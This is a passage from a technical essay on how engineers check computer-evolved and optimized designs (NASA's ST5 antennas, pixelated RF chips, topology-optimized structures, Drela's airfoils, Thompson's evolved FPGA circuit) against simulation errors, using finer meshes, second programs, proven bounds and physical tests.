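ST5-3-10 never flew. While it was going through flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40°, a range that includes the zenith, the direction along the antenna's axis. In two papers from around the time of the launch, Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the four-armed design could not meet this requirement because its symmetry produces a null (a direction with no radiation) at the zenith.

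A short calculation shows why. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the electric field that one arm produces at a distant point on the axis. A wave's electric field is at right angles to its direction of travel, so $\mathbf{e}$ is horizontal. The next arm is the same arm turned by 90°, so its field is $R\mathbf{e}$, where $R$ stands for a 90-degree rotation. All four arms get the same signal from a single wire and are equally far from the point overhead, so the total field is

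$$\mathbf{e} + R\mathbf{e} + R^2\mathbf{e} + R^3\mathbf{e} = 0,$$

since two 90-degree rotations reverse a horizontal vector, which makes $R^2\mathbf{e} = -\mathbf{e}$ and $R^3\mathbf{e} = -R\mathbf{e}$. Opposite arms cancel, however they bend. No amount of further evolution could have removed the null while the program insisted on four identical arms. A quadrifilar helix normally avoids the problem with its phasing circuit, which feeds the arms a quarter of a cycle apart.

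The team therefore switched to a single arm. It also banned branches, because it had found branching antennas hard to make precisely enough. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the gain had to be nearly the same all the way around the axis. In the new score, the team replaced the factor $L$ with one that penalized variation in the gain. Less than a month after the change of orbit, the program had produced an antenna called ST5-33-142-7, and the team had built a prototype. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a short NASA summary, the team built and tested two new designs, and NASA approved one for flight.

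The antenna that flew was scored with a larger safety margin than ST5-3-10. Between 40° and 80°, where the requirement was still 0 dBic, the new score penalized any gain below 2 dBic, and below 0 dBic each further decibel counted three times as much. It is uncertain whether the scoring also protected against manufacturing errors by testing random changes to the antenna's wires. Linden and colleagues describe the revised scoring in detail without mentioning such changes. According to a bibliographer's note on the article by Hornby and colleagues, the team randomized designs to imitate manufacturing errors and kept the worse score, but the note does not identify the antenna.

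ST5-33-142-7 passed its own test in the Goddard chamber, and the satellites launched on March 22, 2006. Linden and colleagues describe the antenna as the first computer-evolved hardware in space and say that it worked throughout the mission. They give no measurements of its gain in orbit, so the flight shows that the antenna was good enough, but not how closely it matched the calculation.

Each satellite carried two antennas, so the papers also compare combinations of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices reached an efficiency of 38 percent, a helix with an evolved antenna reached 80 percent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 percent. These numbers are hard to interpret because the papers don't define the percentage, the accompanying plot of measurements covers only the first two combinations, and its caption names the evolved antenna as ST5-104.33, which is not the one that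 flew. The numbers also compare antennas with each other rather than with their simulations.

### What agreement with a measurement shows

A successful measurement is strong evidence against a simulator artifact. If an antenna scored well only because of a numerical fault, we would not expect it to produce the right gain in hundreds of directions in a real chamber. A real effect that NEC4 leaves out could also have helped the antenna, but only by luck.

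How well a measurement tests a model depends on what it is compared with. Lohn and colleagues plotted the measured gain of ST5-3-10 with a box marking the acceptable values. This shows whether the antenna meets its gain requirement, but it is a weak test of NEC4. If NEC4 predicted 3 dBic in some direction and the antenna reached only 1 dBic, the measured gain would still be inside the box, although the prediction was off by a factor of about 1.6 in power.

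The requirements also covered only two frequencies and a limited range of angles. An antenna can meet them all even if the simulation is wrong about something nobody measured, such as the gain at a third frequency, and two errors can cancel at the measured points. Comparing the full predicted and measured curves would test whether the model includes the effects that matter. The comparison would preferably include quantities that the search never optimized, since the search could not have exploited errors in those.

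Derek Linden, one of the ST5 team, had made comparisons closer to this several years earlier. His doctoral thesis, *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* (Linden, 1997), describes three kinds of antenna that he evolved with an older version of the same code, NEC2. The strangest was the "crooked-wire genetic antenna", made of several straight wires joined end to end at odd angles. He designed it to cover the whole sky above it with circular polarization, and its gain varied by less than 4 dB over that hemisphere. For a six-wire version, Linden plotted the computed and measured patterns together. For a seven-wire version 8.66 cm high, he also computed and measured how the pattern changed with frequency. He reports that measurements verified the results.

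His other two antennas looked more conventional. One was a monopole (a single upright wire) with an extra loop of wire, and its gain varied by only 0.4 dB on average across the hemisphere. The other was a Yagi, the television antenna with a row of parallel rods, and it had about 1 dB more gain than conventional Yagis. Measurements confirmed both figures. The same method and kind of simulation therefore produced both conventional-looking and very unfamiliar designs that worked when built.

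Linden also found that two versions of his algorithm produced crooked-wire antennas with nearly identical scores but quite different shapes. Apparently many odd arrangements of wire do this job about equally well. If so, the details of any one of them are partly an accident of the run that produced it, and an engineer may not find a reason for every bend.

Linden and colleagues later added an intermediate step between search and construction when they evolved an antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite. The antenna was a stack of metal crosses of different sizes. They began with about 150 runs of up to 50,000 evaluations each, then did two rounds of refinement, for a total of up to 25 million evaluations in NEC4. Most of the 23 finalists came close to the specification, and one exceeded it.

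The team recalculated that design in WIPL-D, which it considered more accurate than NEC4. If the design had owed its score to a fault in NEC4, a program with different faults would probably have exposed it. But the team then used another evolutionary algorithm to tune the design in WIPL-D, so the search could exploit errors in that program too. The independent check on the final version was therefore to build the antenna and measure it. The team describes the measurements as largely consistent with the simulation.

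### Chips that look like QR codes

The most active work of this kind is now on radio-frequency chips, which handle the signals in phones, radar and satellites. Besides transistors, such a chip contains flat metal structures that guide signals, combine them and match one part of the circuit to the next. Engineers normally assemble these structures from templates such as coils and transmission lines. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead divides the area into a grid and uses a program to choose which tiles to fill with metal. The resulting layouts look like QR codes. Even a grid of 18 by 18 tiles has $2^{324}$, or about $10^{97}$, possible layouts.

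*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes how the group designs such structures for power amplifiers. Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues extended the work in *Nature Communications* in December 2024 with a method that creates both the metal structures and the associated circuits (Wireless Design Online, *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design*, 2025). In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also spoke of failures, which according to SciTechDaily include faulty arrangements and hallucinated elements that don't work.

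Some such failures are to be expected because these methods score layouts with a neural-network surrogate. The Princeton group acknowledges in *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* that accurate predictors can be hard to train for such varied shapes, but it believes the right modeling approach solves the problem.

Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a program led by Sengupta. His group presented power amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz that year, and in 2026 it presented a method for designing low-noise amplifiers in a controllable style, from "classical" to "non-intuitive". This description of the method comes from the title of the group's paper, which *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated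 Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites. If designers can choose how strange a circuit looks, its strangeness is partly a matter of taste rather than a requirement for good performance.

Two papers from June 2026, both on Doherty amplifiers, show how designers check such a structure in stages. These amplifiers save energy by using one transistor for ordinary signals and bringing in a second for the peaks. A metal structure called a combiner joins the two transistors' outputs, and in both papers a program laid it out tile by tile. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) compared a neural network's predictions with a full electromagnetic simulation and found only minor discrepancies from 2.6 to 2.8 GHz. The designers then developed two amplifiers that differed only in their combiners.

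*Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports measurements of a finished amplifier. Its output was 44 dBm (about 25 watts) and stayed within 0.3 dB (7 percent) of that across the intended frequencies. The output depends on the transistors as well as the combiner, so this tests the combiner, which is the strange part, only indirectly. But the output would probably have varied more if the combiner had behaved very differently from its simulation.

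*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), a university news article, describes the method of Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student of Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC). The program starts from a recognizable shape such as a spiral and randomly adds or removes metal in up to seven layers of the chip. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. The method does not use a neural network. Chenna calculates that generating enough examples to train one for structures this complicated would take decades.

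The program considers only layouts that existing factories can produce, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured several of the chips. One power amplifier reached over 30 percent efficiency. Gruet does not give the simulated values, so her article is evidence that the chips work, but not that they work as predicted.

Chenna and Hashemi both admit that they cannot explain why their geometries outperform conventional ones. These chips still differ from Thompson's tone discriminator, because the program scored them in simulation, where only modeled effects could influence the score. The designers lack a description of those effects that a person can follow.

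### Reading a strange layout as a circuit

The lack of such a description matters when something goes wrong. Zhou and Sengupta write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) that little research has examined how pixelated structures work, and that designers have no established method for finding the fault when a search fails or a chip's performance shifts after manufacture. They mention one exception, in which another team measured the electric field close to a pixelated filter and found current patterns resembling coupled lines and stubs, which are standard textbook components.

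Zhou and Sengupta tested whether a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, could find such parts from the layout alone. They gave it the grid as text, with no calculator or other tools, and asked for an equivalent circuit, a network of ordinary components that would behave the same way. Across 22 layouts, the model's only mistake in identifying how the metal connected was missing one isolated tile.

The model's numerical predictions were less accurate. For eight evolved layouts, Zhou and Sengupta compared the predicted and simulated reflection coefficients, which describe the size and timing of the reflected wave. The average difference was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for always guessing the standard value of 50 ohms. Much of the error arose because the model systematically placed features about 16 percent too low in frequency. When Zhou and Sengupta corrected for that shift, the error fell from 0.28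 to 0.08 over a slightly narrower range of frequencies, although they had fitted the correction to the same eight designs.

They used eight looped lines that they drew by hand to find a possible cause of a similar error. In these loops, signals take several paths and cancel at certain frequencies. A textbook formula based on the length of each path predicted cancellation frequencies that were too low by a factor of 1.20. When they corrected for the bends, which make a path electrically shorter than it looks, the factor fell to 1.03. The bends would have been an unmodeled effect for someone using only the textbook formula, but the full simulation had included them from the start.

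The practical test used seven evolved layouts that had failed their specifications. The language model could change at most twelve tiles in each and request five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one, it identified a large metal plate connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to disconnect the plate from ground and attach it to the signal path as a capacitor. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 dB to 0.42 dB, and the simulation gave 0.46 dB.

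That prediction suggests that the model captured something real about how the layout worked, at least in this case. The overall success rate is harder to judge because Zhou and Sengupta did not compare their method with an ordinary search limited to the same number of tiles and simulations. They also checked every repair only in simulation. The seven layouts had failed in simulation because the search had not found a good enough design, so the experiment doesn't show whether an equivalent circuit would help with a chip that passes in simulation but fails when built and measured.

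### An antenna for neutrinos

Evolved antennas for science instruments are at an earlier stage. *Designing Optimized Antennas for Science Applications Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes one for the Askaryan Radio Array, which is designed to detect radio pulses from neutrinos that strike the Antarctic ice. Their program combines blocks, cylinders, cones and spheres into antennas that fit down a borehole 15 cm wide.

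Scoring takes two simulations. The first calculates the antenna's gain, and the second sends 1.2 million imaginary neutrinos into the ice and counts how many the antenna would detect. The score is the effective volume,

$$[V\Omega]_{\text{eff}} = 4\pi \, V_{\text{ice}} \, \frac{N_{\text{detected}}}{N_{\text{simulated}}},$$

which expresses the detector's sensitivity as an amount of ice, multiplied by the range of directions from which neutrinos arrive. Because the neutrinos are random, the same antenna gets a slightly different score each time, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 km³ sr.

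This is a simple case of the optimizer's curse. The program scored each antenna once and kept breeding from the highest-scoring ones, so an antenna with a lucky score could spread its features through the population. Rolla and colleagues call these antennas "lucky performers". After about 6,000 evaluations, they raised the number of neutrinos to 3 million and rescored all the antennas, and the top scores fell slightly.

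The best antenna had a final score of 5.61 and the fifth best 5.44, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the order of the top five means little. In the simulation, they outperform the antenna now in use. To see where the advantage came from, Rolla and colleagues sorted the detected neutrinos by direction. The evolved antenna was sensitive to the same directions as the current one and detected more neutrinos in most of them, so the advantage is less likely to come from a glitch at one particular angle.

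All of these results come from simulations that model the antennas as hollow shapes of perfectly conducting metal. Simulating more neutrinos reduces the random error but cannot reveal a mistake in how the programs model the metal or the ice.

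## Optimized structures and airfoils: errors found by computation alone

Further calculation reveals some simulation errors before anyone builds anything. Topology optimization provides clear examples, because the same program can produce a sound structure that looks like bone and a checkerboard that is stiff only in the simulation.

### From densities to a structure

The cells whose densities the program adjusts are finite elements, usually small squares or cubes. The program describes how each one deforms by the displacements of a few points called nodes, in the simplest case its corners. For a given set of densities $\rho$, it solves

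$$K(\rho)\,u = f$$

for the displacements $u$ of all the nodes under the loads $f$, where the matrix $K$ contains the stiffness of every element. The usual score is the compliance,

$$c = f^{T}u,$$

which multiplies each load by the distance that its point of application moves. A stiff structure has a low compliance. The program minimizes $c$ while keeping the total material below a limit, for example 30 percent of the region.

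The answer should consist of solid and empty cells, with little in between. Most programs encourage this with a rule called SIMP ("solid isotropic material with penalization"), which gives cell $i$ the stiffness

$$E_i = \rho_i^{\,p} E_0,$$

where $E_0$ is the stiffness of the solid material and $p$ is usually 3. A half-dense cell then costs half as much material as a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness, so filling one cell and emptying another is normally the better choice.

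The program can calculate the effect of every density from displacements it already has:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial \rho_i} = -p\,\rho_i^{\,p-1}\,u_i^{T} k\, u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ contains the displacements of the cell's nodes, and $k$ is the stiffness matrix of a solid cell. The factor $u_i^T k\,u_i$ is twice the elastic energy a solid cell would store if it deformed the same way. The program moves material from cells where the benefit is small to cells where it is large, solves the equations again, and repeats until the layout stops changing.

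### Why the results look like bone

Material therefore collects along the lines of strongest tension and compression, which often curve and branch. Bone also thickens where it carries more load, which probably explains why the shapes resemble it. The program only has to model ordinary elasticity to produce them.

The Australian engineer Anthony Michell derived similar ones by hand in 1904. Suppose a load $F$ hangs midway between two supports that are $2a$ apart and can only push upward, and the frame must stay above the line between them. If every bar works at its maximum stress $\sigma$, a bar of length $L_j$ that carries a force $N_j$ has the volume $|N_j| L_j/\sigma$. Now imagine moving all the points of the region slightly, so that no line stretches or shrinks by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. Because the frame is in balance, the work $W$ that the external forces would do in this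 movement equals the sum of each bar force times the bar's change in length. For a total volume $V$, this gives

$$W \le \varepsilon \sum_j |N_j| L_j = \varepsilon \sigma V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V \ge \frac{W}{\varepsilon\sigma}.$$

One such movement gives $W = \pi\varepsilon F a$ for this load, so every frame of bars needs a volume of at least $\pi F a/\sigma$. The ideal frame, a half-circle arch joined to the load by a continuous fan of spokes, has exactly this volume. Frames with arches made of a few straight pieces come close to it:

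| Straight pieces in the arch | Volume, in units of $Fa/\sigma$ | Excess over the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 27% |
| 4 | 3.31 | 5% |
| 8 | 3.18 | 1.3% |
| continuous arch | 3.14 | 0% |

For a single load, the frame that needs the least volume at a given stress is also the stiffest for its volume. This is why a program that minimizes compliance with little material produces something like an arch with spokes.

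If a program reported a frame of bars with a volume of 3.0, the designer would know that the calculation contained an error, but not where. But the bound has to suit the problem. A solid sheet can carry forces in two directions with the same material, so a design with broad solid areas can be correct even if its volume is below Michell's bound.

### Checkerboards

The same method can fill part of a structure with alternating solid and empty squares. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) attributes this to the artificial stiffness of simple elements.

 

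The usual square element has a node at each corner and edges that always stay straight. In a checkerboard, solid squares touch only at their corners. A real contact like this can transmit almost no force because it has no width, but in the calculation two squares that share a node pass the full force through it. When the program stretches the whole board, the only extra movement the corners could make would distort every square without relieving the stretch. Each solid square therefore deforms as it would inside a solid sheet, and the board has exactly half the stiffness of solid material in every direction.

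No real material can match that. Zvi Hashin and Shmuel Shtrikman proved limits on the stiffness of mixtures in 1963. For a flat sheet with a solid fraction $\rho$ and the same stiffness in all directions, their limit is

$$\frac{E}{E_0} \le \frac{\rho}{3-2\rho}.$$

At half density this gives one quarter, so the calculated checkerboard is twice as stiff as the best possible arrangement:

| Half-filled sheet | Stiffness as a fraction of solid |
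|---|---|
| Checkerboard, calculated with four-node elements | 1/2 |
| Best real arrangement with equal stiffness in all directions | 1/4 |
| Uniform density of one half, under SIMP with $p = 3$ | 1/8 |
| Real checkerboard whose squares just touch | about 0 |

The SIMP rule itself stays within the limit at every density if $p$ is at least 3. The error comes from how the elements join, and penalizing intermediate densities makes it worse, because a checkerboard contains only solid and empty cells and so is not penalized.

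A designer can expose the error by keeping the pattern and dividing every square into smaller elements, which can deform more freely near the corners. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) reports such a test on a checkerboard that had scored well with 8,192 elements. The score got steadily worse as the number of elements increased to 256 times that. The estimated error hardly changed, because the many corner contacts make the calculation converge very slowly. An error estimate that doesn't improve with refinement is itself a warning.

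*Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) lists the usual remedies. One is to use elements with more nodes, whose edges can bend. Another is to calculate the displacements on a finer mesh than the one that holds the densities. The most common is a filter, which replaces each density with a weighted average of its neighborhood:

$$\tilde\rho_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\rho_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max(0,\; r - d_{ij}),$$

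where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two cells and $r$ is the filter's radius. If the radius covers several cells, a checkerboard blurs into a uniform gray with about an eighth of the solid stiffness, and its advantage disappears.

*Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* describes proofs that, with suitable filters and similar methods, a best design exists and checkerboards can't persist as the elements shrink. A filter without such guarantees could just tidy the picture and leave the designer unsure what problem the program had solved.

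### Finer meshes and one-node hinges

In *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, Sigmund and Petersson distinguish checkerboards from mesh dependence, in which a finer mesh leads to a qualitatively different design. For example, refining the mesh may change a frame with four struts into one with twenty.

Much of the improvement from adding finer members can be real, even though it looks like another numerical fault. In Michell's example, going from two straight pieces to eight saves a fifth of the material, and the ideal frame has infinitely many spokes. Without a minimum thickness, the design problem may have no finite solution. Designers set a smallest feature size to avoid this, for example by fixing the filter's radius in millimeters instead of cells.

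Rechecking a shape on a finer mesh is different from running the whole search again on that mesh. When the designer rechecks the same shape, a sound frame should keep nearly the same calculated stiffness, while a checkerboard loses most of it. When the designer reruns the search, a different shape may come out even if the first one was sound. Sigmund and Petersson add that different settings can lead to different designs on the same mesh, because the search can stop at a design that is better only than similar ones.

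Another false design appears in compliant mechanisms, which move by bending instead of turning on pins, as a one-piece gripper does. The score increases with movement at the output, so a flexible joint that still transmits force improves it. Two solid regions that meet at a single node form a perfect hinge in the calculation, because the node transmits force but doesn't resist rotation. A real joint of zero width would break, and a thicker one would resist bending. Like the checkerboard, this hinge depends on a corner that is too strong in the model, but it also depends on that corner turning too easily.

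A filter can make such hinges less extreme but may not remove them. A stronger remedy is to score three versions of each design: the intended one, one with its edges worn back, and one with its edges built up. The worn version breaks at the hinge, so a program that uses the worst of the three scores will avoid such hinges. This also protects against printers and cutting tools that make everything slightly too thin or too thick. The ST5 team protected its antennas in a similar way, by altering their wires.

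### Effects missing from a stiffness score

Refining the mesh can't make up for physics that the equations omit, and the most important omission is often buckling. The basic equation $Ku = f$ describes a structure that deforms in proportion to its load, so a thin strut in compression just gets shorter. A real one suddenly bows sideways at the load

$$P = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2},$$

if its ends can rotate freely. For a square strut of width $t$, $I = t^4/12$. Replacing one strut with four that are half as wide leaves the total cross-section and the compliance unchanged, but each new strut buckles at a sixteenth of the original load, and all four together carry only a quarter of it. The score gives the program no reason to avoid this change.

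Engineers usually check for buckling after the optimization and thicken whatever fails, which can waste material. Clausen, Aage and Sigmund (2016), in *Exploiting Additive Manufacturing Infill in Topology Optimization for Improved Buckling Load*, instead designed beams with a solid shell and a porous filling. They printed and tested these alongside solid beams optimized under the same conditions, and found that the beams with porous filling could have over four times the buckling load.

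Adding buckling to the search means finding the load factor $\lambda$ at which

$$(K + \lambda G)\,\varphi = 0$$

has a solution other than zero, where $G$ describes how the stresses alter the stiffness and $\varphi$ is the buckled shape. The search tends to strengthen the structure against its weakest way of buckling until several ways become equally weak. In *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2026), one optimized plate had its four lowest buckling values all at 0.7500. Such coincidences complicate the calculation, and they can make a real structure more sensitive to small imperfections.

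Fatigue is harder to detect from the compliance score, because cracks start where stress is highest, while compliance sums deformation over the whole structure. A small notch may double the local stress but hardly change the compliance. If a part's life falls with the fifth power of stress, doubling the stress shortens its life by a factor of 32.

Physical tests often leave the same gap. The review *From Biological Models to Industrial Production* notes that one comparison of bio-inspired and topology-optimized beams apparently tested only one beam of each design and did not test fatigue, manufacturing tolerance or variation between copies.

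### Printed columns under load

For *Extremal Structures with Embedded Pre-Failure Indicators* (2024; journal version 2025), Christensen, Engqvist and colleagues built and crushed four designs whose scores included buckling. They printed each design in an elastic resin as a column 12 cm high, 6 cm wide and 4 cm thick, filled with a fine triangular lattice.

The search used a coarse two-dimensional model that treats the lattice as a smooth material whose properties depend on its local density. The team then recalculated each finished lattice in three dimensions, including large deformations, before the test. The numbers below are the compression at failure divided by 12 mm. In the three-dimensional calculation and the test, failure means that the stiffness has dropped to 70 percent of its initial value.

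| Design | Search's model | Detailed calculation | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on buckling inside the lattice | 2.07 | 0.846 | 0.597 |
| Limit on buckling inside the lattice | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| With a region that buckles early as a warning | 1.44 | 1.85 | 2.13 |
| Same, but able to stand without that region | 1.30 | 1.81 | 1.82 |

The design with the highest score failed first, at 29 percent of the predicted compression. Its thin lattice walls buckled individually, which the coarse model could not represent without the extra limit. Adding that limit lowered the score by a quarter and more than tripled the measured result. The search had favored designs in which the missing effect was large, a severe form of the optimizer's curse.

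The detailed calculation had already reduced the first design's predicted value from 2.07 to 0.846, so the designers could have rejected the design without printing anything. The test result was lower still, which the calculation did not predict. Christensen and colleagues found that stresses left over from printing had buckled some of the walls before the test began.

The second design first bowed out of its plane, despite its thickness, and then snapped into a sideways bend. The search's flat model could not predict this behavior, though the detailed calculation did predict the first bow. Measured and calculated failure are not entirely comparable, because converting the smooth designs into real lattices added 7 to 11 percent to the material, which raised the numbers obtained after the conversion.

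In the third design, a small region was supposed to buckle visibly, as a warning, at 35 to 40 percent of the compression that would destroy the column. The measured figure was 39.6 percent, within the target. But the column survived longer than the detailed calculation predicted, which Christensen and colleagues attribute to walls in the warning region that touched and braced one another. The optimization had left out such contact, so it could not have selected the design for this effect. Without the bracing, the calculation put the warning at 44.1 percent, outside the target.

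For the fourth design, the team required the column to remain stable even if the warning region carried no load. Removing that region from the calculation showed whether the rest of the column depended on it. The calculated and measured failure points then agreed to within 1 percent, and the measured warning came at 36.6 percent.

*Minimum-weight frames under subresonant harmonic excitation* (2026) reports that a printed frame's first three natural frequencies were 1.1, 5.2 and 4.0 percent above the predictions. This good agreement supports the calculated stiffness and mass but provides little evidence about strength.

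*Topology-Optimized Pneumatic Soft Actuator* (2026) describes a printed rubber-like device that moved as intended at the pressure used in its design. But between rest and that pressure, its measured response was almost a straight line, while the simulation predicted a clear curve. Agreement at the design pressure is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate at other pressures.

### A wing with a billion elements

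A strange result can also come from elements that are too large. *TopWing* (Aage, Sigmund and colleagues, 2016) quotes an earlier study by Dunning and colleagues, whose optimized wing looked nothing like the usual ribs (which run from front to back) and spars (which run from root to tip). Dunning and colleagues suggested that either the problem lacked some physics, loads or constraints that would have produced ribs and spars, or the new layout was a promising direction.

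Aage and colleagues suspected that the mesh resolution was the problem. The earlier mesh had about 150,000 elements, up to 10 cm long, too coarse to represent thin internal walls. They optimized a wing about 28 meters long with up to 1.075 billion elements, none longer than 0.8 cm. Each run took one to five days on 8,000 processor cores.

The result contained ribs and spars, though its details still differed from a conventional wing. Resolution was therefore a third explanation, which probably accounts for at least some of the earlier strangeness. The new program did not specify ribs, so their return also supports the conventional layout.

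The finished study, *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017), estimates by calculation that the design would weigh 2 to 5 percent less than current wings and save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft each year. The 2016 work considered cruise flight at two angles and the load from the engine, but left out buckling, vibration and the way a wing's bending changes the airflow around it. Existing wings have to withstand all of these, so some of the saved material might have to be put back.

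Aage and colleagues do not report a load test of the wing. They propose checking such a design against more than 100 load situations and, if it fails any, adding those to the optimization and starting again. They expected industrial use only after a few decades.

### Airfoils tuned to a few conditions

Considering more load cases matters even when the physics is right. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used a program to reduce the drag of an airfoil he had designed for *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft. He compared the new shapes only by calculation.

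Drela first scored the airfoil at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. (The lift and drag coefficients are the forces on the wing, scaled to remove the effects of its size and the airspeed.) Without constraints, the airfoil became too thin to build, so he fixed its thickness at two places, its angles at the front and rear edges, and its tendency to pitch. With 40 free shape parameters, the drag coefficient fell 16 percent, from about 0.0099 to 0.0084. Drela's text gives values ten times as large and a reduction of 13 percent, but his plot supports the smaller values.

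At slightly different lift coefficients the advantage disappeared, and the more freedom the program had, the narrower the useful range became. On a slow wing, the smooth flow near the surface can separate, become turbulent and reattach, enclosing a bubble of slow air that increases drag. The program had added a small bump to the surface to fill this bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes, and the bump then makes the flow worse.

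When Drela scored the drag at two lift coefficients, the program put two bumps in the airfoil. When he scored it at six, the program made six bumps, each placed to reduce drag at one of the scored lift coefficients, and drag rose between those coefficients. The six-point airfoil had slightly less drag than the original over part of the range, but its shape would have been difficult to build in a light aircraft.

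The same thing happened to an airfoil for fast aircraft. When it was scored only at 0.74 times the speed of sound, its drag coefficient fell 37 percent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, because the new shape removed the shock wave above the wing. But drag rose considerably at lower speeds and climbed rapidly above the scored speed. Scoring at four speeds gave a more useful airfoil, again with a small bump for each speed.

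These bumps depend on effects that the model includes, so they are neither checkerboards nor products of missing physics. Drela says that the program correctly solved the problem he had set. Refining the mesh would probably have confirmed its answer, but calculating the drag between the scored conditions immediately revealed the design's weakness.

Drela suggests that the number of conditions must grow roughly in proportion to the number of shape parameters, because finer control lets the program fit smaller features of the flow. Each extra condition requires its own flow calculation, so this soon takes a lot of computing time. A designer can instead limit the curvature or use fewer parameters, but this may exclude a better shape.

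### Choosing a check before building

A designer needs to choose checks that can catch the suspected fault. The natural first step is to recalculate a fixed shape's score on successively smaller elements. If the score changes by 4 percent, then 1 percent, then a quarter of a percent as the element size halves each time, the calculation is converging. A score that keeps changing by similar amounts still depends on the element size, not just the shape.

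A second program, like the one used to recheck the TDRS-C antenna, has to work differently from the first to catch its errors. Two programs that use the same four-node squares would make the same error on a checkerboard. They can also share an error because they solve the same incomplete equations. Christensen and colleagues learned more from a calculation that included large deformations and the lattice's real shape than they could have from repeating the coarse calculation in another program.

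Checking a score against a proven bound takes almost no effort and doesn't require a second simulation. The check can rule out an impossible score, but a score below the limit may still be wrong. If a calculation gave a half-filled sheet 20 percent of a solid sheet's stiffness when the real figure was 5 percent, checking it against the Hashin–Shtrikman limit would miss the error, because 20 percent is below the limit.

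Extra conditions, too, should be ones the search has not used. Drela's results suggest putting some of them between the scored conditions, where a designer might otherwise assume that performance varies smoothly.

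## Circuits evolved on real hardware: the tone discriminator and the accidental radio

The program that evolved the tone discriminator measured each candidate on a chip, so there was no calculation of the circuit's behaviour to check with a finer mesh, a second program or a proven bound. Thompson had to find out afterwards which physical effects the finished circuit depended on. He and his colleagues at Sussex switched off parts of it, moved it, heated it, simulated it and rebuilt it from other components. They worked out most of how it operates, but not how it measures time.

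### The chip and the task

Thompson used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 64 by 64 cells, and limited the search to a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbors. It can compute any logical function of two of them, or act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one signal selects which of two others passes through. On each side, the cell sends out either its own result or a signal arriving from another side. All connections run one way, so two outputs can never drive the same wire. No string of configuration bits can therefore damage the chip, and the search could load random strings without checking them.

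The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves of about 1 kHz and 10 kHz, which stay high for 500 and 50 microseconds at a time. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a signal that went through all 100 cells in turn would come out within half a microsecond, 1 percent of the shorter pulse's length.

An engineer would normally add either a clock, which provides steady pulses to count against, or a capacitor that charges through a resistor at a known rate. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible.

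### Why gates without a clock are analog

In most digital circuits the clock also keeps the gates digital. A gate's output needs time to reach 0 or 5 volts, and it passes through every voltage in between. A simple model of gate $i$ is

$$\tau_i \frac{dv_i}{dt} = F_i(\text{inputs}) - v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is its output voltage, $\tau_i$ is a few nanoseconds, and $F_i$ is the voltage at which the gate would settle if its inputs stayed still. $F_i$ is nearly always close to 0 or 5 volts. As long as signals travel in one direction, every gate settles soon after the inputs stop changing, and the designer can ignore everything except the final zeros and ones.

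Feedback changes this. Suppose a gate inverts its input, and its output feeds back into that input. Logically, the output would have to be 1 whenever it is 0. The real gate either settles at some voltage in between or oscillates, depending on its delay and amplification. Digital designers therefore let signals go round a loop only at controlled moments, usually clock ticks, spaced so that every gate has time to settle.

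The candidate circuits in Thompson's search had no clock and could contain loops. Many coupled equations like the one above describe each circuit's behavior, apart from whatever real effects those equations leave out.

### How the circuit developed

Apart from a constant factor, the score was

$$\left|\,k_1 \sum_{1\text{ kHz}} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{10\text{ kHz}} i_t\,\right|,$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over test tone $t$, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the nearly equal constants that correct for the measuring circuit. In earlier experiments, Thompson had recorded only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1. Those failed, and he concluded that a score has to reward very small improvements. The absolute value signs let the search assign the high voltage to either tone, and the best circuits did in fact change over partway through:

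| Round | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | a copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | mostly high for 1 kHz, a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | correct, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | no visible errors |

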